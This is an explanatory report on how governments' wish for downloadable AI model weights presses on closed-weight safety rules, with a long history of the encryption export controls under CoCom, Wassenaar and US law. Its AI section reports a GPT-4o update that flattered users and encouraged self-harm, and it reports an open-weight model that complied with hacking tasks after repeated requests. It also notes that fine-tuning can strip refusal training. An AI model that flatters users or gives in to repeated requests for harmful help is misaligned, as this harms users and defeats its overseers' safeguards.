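# Government demand for open-weight AI models and its pressure on frontier release restrictions

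## Open weights, closed weights and what governments want

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Any sufficiently powerful computer with the file can use the weights to calculate an answer to a user's text. The strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are closed-weight, which means the developer keeps the file private and sells hosted access, or use of the model over the internet through an app, a website or a programming interface (API). Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

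Many governments care whether a model's weights are open because they want AI that no foreign company or state can switch off, and downloading the weights is one way to get it. But most safety measures for the most capable models depend on the developer keeping the weights and being able to monitor, limit or end their use. If enough governments want the weights, the rules that keep them closed may come under pressure.

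People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach a restrictive licence. The weights are enough to run and modify a model, so these limits hardly affect misuse. They matter more to governments, which cannot rebuild a model from scratch or check what went into it with the weights alone.

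### What publication changes

Whoever has the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model without telling anyone, retrain it on new examples (fine-tuning) and pass on copies. They don't need the developer's consent, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show why an open-weight release, unlike a closed one, cannot be undone. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over three million downloads a month from a single hosting site. Such sites can delete a model, which stops casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can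 upload it elsewhere. A developer can still release a closed model's weights later, so it can correct a mistaken decision to wait but not a mistaken release.

A closed-weight safety regime is any set of laws, orders or company policies that limits risk by keeping the weights with the developer and controlling who gets access. Publishing the weights affects some of the regime's tools more than others.

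| Tool | With closed weights | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing customers | The developer checks who is asking and bans abusers | Anyone can download; a ban has no effect |
| Monitoring use | The developer sees requests and can spot patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing of private use |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Separate software blocks dangerous exchanges | The user leaves the filter out |
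| Training the model to refuse | Works until a user finds a wording that gets round it | Fine-tuning can remove it |
| Repairing flaws | One update reaches every user | Users may ignore the update |
| Recall | The developer ends the service | Existing copies go on working |
| Keeping dangerous material out of the training data | The model lacks the knowledge | Much of the protection can survive |

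Monitoring is the loss that is easiest to underrate, because it leaves no visible gap in the model itself. In 2024 OpenAI told the US telecommunications agency, whose report on open models includes NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, that it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and had disrupted their operations. Had those weights been public, the company argued, the same hackers could have run the models on their own machines and never come into contact with OpenAI at all. (OpenAI sells closed models and has an interest in the argument, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.)

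Refusal training, by contrast, remains in a model when its weights are released, but it is weak. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks. The model occasionally refused, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

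The remaining option is to filter the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later, though it weakens some useful abilities. Casper and colleagues are more cautious. They cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and another in which it did not help with gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering would help against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

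Nearly everything a regulator can do about an open-weight model has to happen before release. Z.AI, a Chinese open-weight developer, accepts this. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), its staff and those of the safety organisation Concordia AI reviewed an existing risk framework for steps that assume the developer can restrict access to a model, monitor it or roll it back. They conclude that the capability levels that trigger precautions should be set lower for open weights. But they also note that the largest models take a great deal of computing power and skill to run, so the danger at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

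Keeping weights closed does not guarantee protection against misuse either. Users keep finding ways past the safeguards of hosted models, and anyone who stole the weights would have the same access as someone who downloads an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

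### Four wishes in one word

Governments call their goal "AI sovereignty", a loose term that can cover both a chip factory and a Catalan chatbot. Belli (2026) defines it in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems and so keep control over them. Few people take it to mean self-sufficiency. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) judge in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no country could be self-sufficient, because minerals, chips, data centres, models and talent come from too many places.

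The narrower issue here is sovereign demand, a government's wish for AI that it can run, adapt and keep without a foreign provider's consent. It combines four wishes, some of which have more to do with weights than others.

Continuity of access has been the most common concern since June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian company Cohere, as saying the episode had "woken everyone up". Cohere sells an alternative, so Gomez has a commercial interest in this view, but a workshop held the same month came to a similar one. Its summary, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, records that reactions abroad focused mainly on an American "kill switch", although the incident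 had also drawn attention to how the model could be misused.

Would hosting on home soil be enough? It depends on who can stop the service. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, sort what the big American cloud companies sell into three arrangements (their institute takes money from several of those companies, though the findings do not flatter them):

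- The American company runs the cloud itself and adds local storage and technical controls. An order from Washington still reaches it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers to fight any such order in court, which amounts to admitting that one could come.
- A local company operates a cloud that uses the American company's technology. This gives some legal shelter, mainly against demands for data.
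- A disconnected installation stands on the customer's premises, with vetted local staff and sometimes no internet link. It is meant to keep running through a cut-off, though Meinhardt and colleagues pass on doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are.

A closed-weight model running on a disconnected system would therefore provide much of the continuity governments want, as long as the contract lasted and the customer could do without updates. Downloaded weights provide more, because there is no contract to lapse and, in AISI's words, they are a base "that providers can't change or deprecate". But running them still requires chips. Open weights would not have shortened Kazakhstan's long wait for its first supercomputer, which resulted from US export controls on Nvidia's processors.

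A government that wants control of its data may only want its records to stay in the country, which a local data centre can ensure whoever owns the model. Keeping those records out of reach of foreign law is harder. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever it is stored, and Chatham House finds that this worries even US allies. At a French Senate inquiry hearing scheduled for 10 June 2025 (French Senate, *Convocation*, 2025), Microsoft France's general counsel could not guarantee that public-sector data would never go to the US government, as Heise's *Not sovereign* reported. Avoiding that risk requires an operator outside American jurisdiction. France is trying this with two ventures, S3NS and Bleu, in which French companies run Google's and Microsoft's technology. Running an open-weight model on a ministry's own servers would also work,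 and would be simpler.

Governments can adapt some models to local language and law without access to the weights. Developers of closed models let customers fine-tune some of them through an API, and OpenAI offers partner countries versions of its products adapted to their languages. This may be enough for a tax office that wants polite and accurate Icelandic. But the customer still cannot inspect the model, retrain it independently or change behaviour the developer has chosen to lock. A government that objects to the values in a foreign model, or wants to retrain it thoroughly for a language the developer neglected, needs the weights. Safety is another reason to want such retraining, because some researchers have found chatbots more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data.

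Of the things governments want, a domestic industry has the most mixed relation to open weights, which help some local firms and compete with others. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A free model spares local firms that expense, and they can fine-tune it, sell services around it and keep the income at home. Hosted access also supports such firms, but they pay a foreign supplier for every use and depend on its terms. For a company that wants to train a national model, a good free model from abroad is competition. NTIA listed as one advantage to the United States that countries with access to open American models might not build their own. Much of the existing localisation work supports this, since it consists mostly of adapting American open-weight models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

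Research institutes inferred these motives from national strategies, which are a poor guide to what ministries will pay for. Tanner and colleagues also list a desire for influence over international rules, which no form of access to a model would satisfy.

### Export control in brief

Governments that want to restrict the release of weights have tended to use export control, an older body of law covering goods and knowledge with military uses. Its main tool is the licence, which permits an exporter to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Officials consider the item, destination, buyer and likely use, and may refuse the licence or attach conditions. A control list identifies the items that need a licence by technical features, such as a chip's performance or an AI model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). In the United States, the Commerce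 Department keeps the list for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Items not on the list can mostly be exported freely, unless the buyer or purpose is restricted.

States can also agree on a common list of items to control. The main forum for dual-use technology is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose roughly forty members include the United States and most of Europe but not China. Members settle the list by consensus, then each writes it into national law and makes its own licensing decisions. A member may also control items that are not on the list. Acting alone is quicker, but buyers can then turn to suppliers in other countries. Officials call the existence of such suppliers "foreign availability", and exporters cite it when they want a control lifted.

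Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A control on weights can therefore apply when an AI company shares them with its own foreign engineers.

Model weights fit the licensing system badly. A licence names a recipient, but a file on a public website has no named recipient, so a government has few options between forbidding publication and exempting it. Hosted access lets foreign users get answers from a model without receiving its weights, and a law about transfers may not cover that unless officials interpret it broadly or legislators amend it.

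### The claim in three links

The argument that sovereign demand puts lasting pressure on closed-weight safety regimes runs as follows:

1. Governments want open weights.
2. Someone supplies open-weight models near the frontier.
3. Demand and supply together lead states to weaken their release restrictions or to exempt open weights from them.

Each link in this chain can fail. Governments that want continuity and legal control over their data may get enough of both from a disconnected installation or a domestic operator. The Stanford memo predicts that countries will combine assured access to foreign models with a domestic fallback, which might be a modified open-weight model. A government that uses open weights only as a fallback may not insist on the best model available.

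The supply of useful open-weight models depends on a few developers, who could stop publishing them, and on governments, which could block publication. It also depends on the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. AISI measured this lag at four to seven months for hacking ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that the figure does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If the leading closed-model companies widen their lead, open-weight models may be too far behind for the purposes governments care about most.

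The link between the demand and supply of open weights and their exemption from restrictions is the least obvious, since the governments that want weights are often not the ones that restrict them. A state may exempt open weights because it decides that its own restriction is pointless when a comparable model is free to download from a rival. Or it may want foreign governments to build on its technology. NTIA argued in 2024 that open American models would strengthen alliances and draw developing countries away from competitors' models, but warned that hostile militaries could use the same models undetected. But a state can also exempt open weights because its own companies lobby for it, or to protect research or free speech, and the rule's wording may be the same whatever the reason. It can also keep its restrictions if it thinks a model is dangerous enough. The Stanford memo acknowledges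 that a serious cross-border incident, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, could lead the governments now asking for sovereignty to care more about shared safety.

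## How CoCom and Wassenaar exempted published and mass-market software

Most Western export laws exempt freely available software, an exemption that goes back to a 1991 decision by the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949 or 1950 (accounts differ) to keep arms, strategic products and technical data from the Soviet bloc. By the end it had seventeen members, who worked from shared control lists. Those lists included encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, because of its military uses. The 1991 decision allowed the export of all mass-market software, including software in the public domain, according to the OECD's *Inventory of Controls on Cryptography Technologies* (1998), a survey of the laws of 29 mostly rich countries. Most members then changed their national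 rules to match.

### Why CoCom gave up control

CoCom left little public record of its reasons. It worked so discreetly that it never published its control lists (Shehadeh 1999, *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports*). The best evidence is indirect and comes from an American advisory group that worked on the same problem in the same year.

The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) bases its conclusions mostly on practical grounds. Software is easy to hide and copy. An agent of a hostile state could buy one copy in the United States and smuggle it home or send it over a telephone line. The subpanel therefore saw only two reasonable policies: lift controls on software that anyone could get, and tightly guard the rest, especially its source code (the human-readable text of a program). It put over-the-counter and public-domain software in the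 first group.

The subpanel also warned that trying to control products that could not be controlled would hurt American companies abroad, waste officials' time and damage the credibility of export controls in general. For computer hardware, it proposed a test for when to stop trying. A product would count as a commodity if it met six of eight criteria, including a million units produced worldwide, a price below $25,000 and makers in at least two countries outside CoCom. For software, it was enough that anyone could buy it from several sources without special qualifications, or that it was in the public domain.

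The subpanel was an American body advising other Americans, and its advice did not bind its parent panel. CoCom's decision closely matches that advice, but this doesn't prove that CoCom acted for the same reasons. There was also less at stake as the Warsaw Pact fell apart. A White House statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) describes CoCom's members dropping items from their lists and easing trade with Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary during that period.

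The exemptions may also reflect a principle, such as free speech or open science. A companion exemption covers "basic scientific research", which practicality alone does not explain, since a laboratory can keep unpublished research to itself. But this is an inference from three words, whereas the practical and commercial arguments are written down. Sovereign demand plays no visible part in those arguments. The subpanel was worried about lost sales and pointless enforcement, not about foreign buyers who feared being cut off.

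### What the notes exempt

CoCom ended on 31 March 1994 (Bureau of Export Administration, *Export Administration Regulations*, 1994). Its former members kept using its lists while they negotiated a successor. In July 1996, 33 states, including these former members, approved the Wassenaar Arrangement, and they began applying its lists that November. The new regime was not aimed at any particular state or bloc, and under its founding document it would not "impede bona fide civil transactions". Much of the technical text was old, however. Digital Data Security Limited, a New Zealand encryption company with a grievance against its own government, compared the two regimes' texts and found them almost identical.

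The exemption for software is called the General Software Note. In the 1996 version, which the OECD reprints, a program escapes control in either of two ways:

1. It is generally available to the public. That means shops sell it "from stock at retail selling points without restriction", whether over the counter, by mail order or by telephone, and the buyer can install it without substantial help from the supplier.
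2. It is "in the public domain".

Wassenaar defines software or technology "in the public domain" as that "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright restrictions do not take an item out of the public domain, as they would under the usual legal meaning of a work that nobody owns. A programmer can therefore keep the copyright, attach a licence and still qualify, as long as people are free to pass the program on. The GNU Project, which campaigns for free software that anyone may copy and change, concluded in *The Wassenaar Arrangement* that the definition seemed to mean something like free software, though it had not asked a lawyer.

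A parallel General Technology Note covers know-how, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals. It exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. It has no exemption for retail sale.

Neither note's exemption depends on what an item can do, whether a foreign rival offers something similar, or how many copies are already in circulation. The subpanel had argued that control was hopeless because the software was already everywhere, but under the second entry of the General Software Note, a new program qualifies on the day its author posts it, when there may be no other copies. That argument is much weaker for a new program or a new open-weight model, because a government that acted before publication could still keep it from leaving the country.

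Model weights could be classed as software or as technology. Wassenaar defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions. Weights are numbers that other software reads, so they fit the definition of technology at least as well, and the United States classed them as technology when it first controlled some of them in January 2025. The classification hardly matters for weights that anyone may download and share, because both notes exempt what is in the public domain. A restrictive licence like Meta's could matter more, because a government that wanted to control the model could argue that it had never been available "without restrictions". The developer could cite the sentence about copyright in response, but that probably wouldn't settle the question.

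### The bargain of December 1998

Encryption was the hardest case for the General Software Note. The Wassenaar list controlled encryption software, but the note exempted any program sold in shops or given away by its author, however strong its encryption. The United States had not applied the note in full to its own exporters, who complained that foreign competitors could sell products that they could not. The US government spent two years trying to persuade the other members to tighten the common rule.

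An expiry date may help explain why governments on both sides of the encryption dispute compromised in 1998. The 1996 list's main control on digital encryption was to last two years and then need unanimous consent to continue in the same form. Members had begun to apply the list in November 1996, so the control had either just run out or was about to when they met in Vienna on 2 and 3 December 1998, under the Swedish chairman named in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Public Statement* (1998). Governments that wanted weaker controls could refuse to renew it, which left those that wanted strong controls at risk of having none. This explanation is inferred from the dates, and the negotiators are not on record as giving it.

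The strength of an encryption program depends partly on the length of its key, measured in bits. Shehadeh gives the number of possible 56-bit keys as 72 quadrillion. Each further bit doubles the number, so a 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities. (These figures are for symmetric encryption, in which the same key locks and unlocks the message.) The new text, extracts of which appear in EFA's *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998*, a page by the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, made four changes that matter here:

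- Products with symmetric keys of up to 56 bits came off the list, however they were sold.
- A sentence added to the General Software Note took encryption out of the retail exemption.
- Encryption got a retail exemption of its own, the Cryptography Note. It repeated the old conditions on sale and installation, and added sale by electronic transaction. But the user must not be able to change the cryptography easily, the exporter had to give the authorities technical details when necessary, and the symmetric key could not exceed 64 bits.
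- The Cryptography Note covered hardware as well as software, whereas the old retail exemption had covered only software.

The public-domain exemption did not change.

Governments gave very different accounts of this deal. The US government said that members had closed "a significant loophole" and done much to put exporters on an equal footing (USIS Washington File, *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision*, 1998). The German government, in a statement translated as *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), said that export controls had been relaxed. It stressed that there would be no "key recovery", a system favoured by the US government in which a third party keeps a means of decrypting data in case the authorities need it. Australian campaigners thought that 33 countries had bowed to American demands. But according to a report that Gilmore (1998) forwarded in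 *Greg Taylor: preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries*, an Australian defence official said that the General Software Note had only ever covered encryption by oversight, and that members had now corrected the mistake.

Most of this disagreement comes from different starting points. A German company that sold 128-bit encryption in shops now needed a licence it hadn't needed before, while one selling a 56-bit custom system no longer needed one. Australia had never applied the exemption to encryption, so any exemption up to 64 bits relaxed its controls.

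For a few days it was unclear whether the exemption for free software had survived. Acting on a newspaper report, the GNU Project began looking for programmers in countries outside Wassenaar to continue its work. An anonymous summary on encryption mailing lists said the exemption for public-domain software was gone. Reinhold (1998) replied in *Re: Text of Wassenaar regulations, with comments* by quoting the second entry of the General Software Note, and Möller (1998), in *Wassenaar summary (and a funny new loophole)*, also read the text as keeping the exemption. The GNU Project later called the episode a false alarm. Two of the internet's technical governing bodies still deplored the outcome in the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), because the changes limited the availability of encryption software.

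Strangely, the campaign against loopholes left the one for public-domain software open, and the American statement does not mention it. Washington may have asked for its removal and failed to get consensus, or perhaps nobody could see how to license a program with no seller or identifiable buyers. Reinhold thought this could help open software. Large organisations had been reluctant to trust it with critical systems, but they might change their minds if it was the only way to get strong security worldwide. A rule that controls commercial software but exempts published software gives foreign buyers a reason to prefer published software. The same could happen with AI models if states restrict hosted access but leave open weights unrestricted.

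### How the 64-bit limit disappeared

The 64-bit limit lasted about two years. The Government of Canada told exporters about the changes in *Export Controls on Cryptographic Goods* (1998), a notice dated 23 December. According to a passage quoted in Harris's *Wassenaar question* (1999), the controls on mass-market products would remain for two years and could be renewed only with the unanimous consent of the member states. Harris, a private individual writing to a mailing list, expected the limit to lapse because Germany and other countries reportedly targeted by Echelon, an American-led surveillance network, would surely not agree to keep it.

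The prediction was right about the outcome, though it may not have been right about the motive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) reports that the members agreed to remove the key-length limit some time after 19 October 2000. A Canadian legal notice, Mondaq's *Consultation on cryptography exemption to licensing of exports of information security technology*, dates the present form of the Cryptography Note to 2000, which puts the decision in the last weeks of that year, just as the two years ran out. The United States changed its rules to match in June 2002, but kept a 30-day government review for the stronger products.

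Under consensus rules, a single member can usually keep an item on the list by blocking its removal. The expiry clause instead let a single government end the limit after two years by declining to renew it. How long any future international control on model weights lasted would also depend heavily on whether it had an expiry date, because any member could then end it by refusing to renew it.

### One program in three forms

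Suppose that in 1999 a programmer writes software that encrypts files with a 128-bit symmetric key, well above both limits, and wants to send it abroad.

When sold boxed in shops, the software meets the Cryptography Note's conditions on sale and installation, and the buyer can't easily alter its encryption. But its key is 64 bits over the limit, so exporting it requires a licence.

The program is a custom system that the supplier adapted and installed for one oil company, so it is not sold from stock and needs substantial support. It therefore fails the retail conditions whatever its key length. Because its key is longer than 56 bits, it needs a licence too, although a ministry may be quite willing to grant one to a respectable customer.

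If the programmer instead posts the source code on a public website and lets anyone copy it, the second entry of the General Software Note applies. The key can then be any length, and the programmer does not need a licence.

| The same 128-bit program | Late 1996 to late 1998 | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed retail product | Exempt | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Custom system | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
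| Freely posted source code | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The Cryptography Note requires that users not be able to change the encryption easily, presumably so that nobody could turn a weak product into a strong one. Yet anyone who downloads the source code can rewrite all of it. Oddly, published source code gives foreign users the most power of the three forms, but it is the only one the text never controlled. A publication exemption for open-weight models would have the same effect.

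### The same text in different countries

The table shows what followed from the common text, but exporters had to deal with a national ministry. Wassenaar is not a binding treaty, and one state may grant a licence that another has refused. A state that approves an essentially identical deal within three years of another's refusal only has to tell the other members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60.

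The OECD's survey, completed in September 1998, shows that countries were already applying the General Software Note differently. Finland, Japan and Britain applied both halves of it. Australia, New Zealand and France did not apply it to encryption software. The United States applied the retail half only to weak encryption, with keys of up to 40 bits, and controlled encryption code even when it was public. Norway was more lenient and accepted internet distribution as enough to qualify, although the 1996 text listed only shop, mail-order and telephone sales.

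States that had adopted the same words could interpret them differently. Dutch officials read "substantial support" and "public domain" strictly, and corrected exporters who had read them more loosely. In Switzerland, a company could need a licence to ship a program to a foreign distributor even if the distributor's sales to the public would be exempt. Denmark had adopted the note as written, yet the GNU Project heard that the Danish Ministry of Commerce had told an administrator to stop offering PGP, a well-known encryption program, for download.

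Countries also disagreed about whether a download was an export, which Wassenaar left to national law. Britain, Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands controlled only tangible goods, so a program posted on a disk could need a licence while the same program sent over the internet did not. Denmark, Finland, Japan, Spain, Switzerland and the United States controlled both. A control limited to physical goods would have been close to useless for model weights, which people mostly download.

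The company behind the New Zealand complaint, which sold an encryption toolkit called cryptlib, reported that Canada had certified the toolkit as exempt while New Zealand's foreign ministry required permits for it. In 1996 the ministry allowed an export only with relatively weak encryption and no source code. Two years later it approved full-strength encryption with source code, under conditions the company called identical. The company estimated that a licence covering all of Switzerland would have required about seven million export requests. As an exporter, it had a stake in the dispute, but the OECD confirms its central claim that New Zealand controlled software which the common text exempted.

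Members' interpretations of the exemption converged little after the key-length limit was removed. Mondaq's *DFAIT begins consultations on mass market exemption to encryption controls* describes Canada's reading of the Cryptography Note as fairly restrictive. Canadian officials were asking exporters to share any more favourable rulings they had obtained from other member governments.

An international exemption therefore doesn't prevent a country from imposing its own controls. Australia could control free encryption software without breaking the arrangement, and a state today could do the same with open weights. But it would be acting alone, and its restrictions might mostly inconvenience its own people, as New Zealand's did in the 1990s.

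### What Wassenaar can still do

Wassenaar decides by consensus, even on admitting new members. Russia, a founder, is still a member, so it could block a control-list entry for dangerous model weights or an amendment removing them from the public-domain exemption. Neither change would bind China, which is not a member and produces some of the strongest open-weight models.

The arrangement has extended its software controls since 1998, adding an entry on intrusion software in 2013, for instance. Members have found it harder to agree since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Western governments have increasingly acted in smaller groups. By mid-2024 Britain, Canada and France had each introduced national controls on quantum computers. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department added quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and other items to its own list, and let exporters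 send many of them without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. In 2025 the European Commission added similar items to the EU's common list without waiting for a Wassenaar decision.

A group of this kind can act without Russia. It works best when its members make most of the world's supply, as they do with advanced chipmaking machines. To control open-weight models, the group would have to include China or accept that foreign buyers could download a Chinese model instead. The United States acted alone when it placed its first control on model weights in January 2025, and it exempted models whose weights were already public.

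## How the United States came to free the export of encryption

Until 1996, American law treated most encryption software as a weapon. In January 2000, the Commerce Department allowed companies to sell it at any strength to almost any private buyer abroad, and let programmers post source code for anyone to download. One popular explanation, that controlling American exports was pointless because buyers could get strong encryption in dozens of countries, can't by itself explain why the controls ended when they did. Free strong encryption had been circulating outside the United States since the early 1990s, years earlier.

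### Encryption as a munition

The State Department's Munitions List covers military items such as missiles and tanks. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, reports that officials could take as long as they liked over an application to export a program on that list and could refuse it on very general grounds. No court could review the decision, and officials could disregard the fact that a foreign company already sold the same thing. For items on the Commerce Department's list, officials had 120 days to decide, and the law required them to consider foreign availability.

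The study's committee concluded, partly from talks with senior officials, that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of encryption that intelligence agencies could not read. The other was to let the government see what American companies were developing, since they had to submit products for approval. Intelligence officials accepted that they would lose ground in the long run, but a control meant only to buy time can still succeed for years.

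From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. The committee could find no analytical basis for that limit and suspected it was a political compromise. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to search. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same a few months later with a single $83,000 computer.

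### PGP and the limits of a free program

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, in June 1991. A bill before the Senate urged companies to ensure that the government could read encrypted messages, and Zimmermann wanted people to have strong encryption before anything like it became law. Others posted the program on American computer networks, and copies soon reached other countries. Much of the second version, released in 1992, came from outside the United States. Programmers in the Netherlands and New Zealand helped to release it, and it used a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key.

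In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether anyone had exported PGP without a licence, with Zimmermann as the main target. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. They would have had to argue that posting a file inside the United States was an export, and the law on this was vague. The National Research Council's committee found no formal document explaining whether the export happened at the upload or the download. It did find a 1994 State Department letter that seemed to allow posting if the name of the file or its directory changed every few minutes and a notice limited the software to Americans and Canadians.

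Encryption code was easier to export in print than as software. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 European volunteers scanned thousands of exported pages of a later version's code and used them to rebuild a working program.

PGP showed that the government could not contain a free program, but it weakened export controls less than one might expect. The National Research Council noted that most people used only the encryption that came with their browser or word processor, and American companies made most of those products. Few foreign companies offered general software with encryption built in. The committee concluded that export controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide, though it also blamed a general lack of interest in security. It added that major powers built their own systems to protect their secrets, which American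 controls could not prevent.

The control also weakened encryption at home. Netscape offered a browser with 40-bit encryption for download, because foreigners could download it too, and sold a boxed version in the United States and Canada with encryption of up to 128 bits. Most Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to get.

### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's list. His order did not let foreign availability count in exporters' favour. It declared that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad, and it barred courts from reviewing the facts about that availability. The usual exemption for published material did not apply either, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still included a notice that its guidance on publication did not cover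 the transferred encryption software.

The government justified its export controls on encryption software by classing the software as a tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* says, in a passage still in force, that the government controls the software "because of this functional capacity to encrypt information" and not because of any ideas it conveys.

The transfer was also meant to promote key recovery through third parties. The idea went back to the Clipper chip of 1993, whose keys the government itself would have held in escrow. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the new rules let a company export 56-bit software without a recovery feature only if it submitted a plan for developing products that had one. This concession was due to end after two years. The administration was using access to foreign markets to get American companies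 to build key recovery into their products.

### What Bernstein and Junger decided

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department classed it as a munition that needed a licence, and Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal trial judge ruled the next year that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The judge later struck down both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department rules that replaced them, as applied to Bernstein.

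The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the latter decision in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that officials could stop speech before it happened. American courts rarely accept prior restraints, and these rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a means of controlling a computer. Even the majority said it was not treating all software as expressive, and left open the status of object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs.

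The court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel. After the rules changed in January 2000, the judges sent the case back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that a textbook chapter containing such code needed no export licence on paper but did need one in electronic form. A trial judge sided with the government in 1998, finding that encryption source code was too functional to count as protected speech. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, calling source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming".

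Although the code was protected speech, the Sixth Circuit said that its function mattered in deciding how much protection it got, and that national security could justify some limits. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules. Neither case produced a lasting appellate ruling that an encryption export control was unconstitutional, and neither settled how far the government could restrict object code.

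### Counting foreign products

Companies that wanted to export encryption relied heavily on surveys of foreign products. The best known in the mid-1990s came from Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, which by March 1996 had listed 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. The National Research Council's committee was unimpressed by the count alone. The company had brochures for all the products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of them. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and found bad security practices, such as a British product that accepted a single-character password. But it had no reason to think that comparable American products were better.

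Estimates of lost sales were even less reliable. The committee could not work out the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Security-only products brought in a few hundred million dollars a year, while all the products that might contain encryption were worth tens of billions. A foreign customer who bought elsewhere might have been avoiding export controls, or might just have wanted a lower price.

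Even so, the National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls, though not eliminating them. It wanted products using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a common cipher with a 56-bit key, to be easy to export, provided that companies gave the government their technical specifications in confidence. It mainly feared that if American companies could not meet growing demand for stronger encryption, foreign competitors would, and the United States would lose both sales and influence over what encryption the world used. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, which suggests that most of them had heard the government's case.

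For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the Trusted Information Systems database by asking for information on specialist mailing lists, reading trade publications and searching the web. By May 1999 they had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. They also bought or downloaded some products, and judged foreign and American ones comparable on average.

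An industry coalition called Americans for Computer Privacy partly funded the work, and Balenson worked for a research arm of Network Associates, the company that by then owned PGP. Both had a stake in the answer. A bigger problem is that the survey counted products rather than users, so an obscure free utility counted as much as a leading firewall. Some of the growth came from searching harder. Mexico's total rose from one product to six when the team discovered a company founded in 1996.

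The survey's examples of individual companies are more persuasive than its total. Baltimore Technologies, based in London, sold software that sent web traffic from 40-bit American browsers through its own 128-bit encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. A government advisory group quoted by Hoffman and colleagues credited it with half of the European internet banking market. Encryption made up at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American export controls on encryption had helped a competitor win business that was mostly in other products and services.

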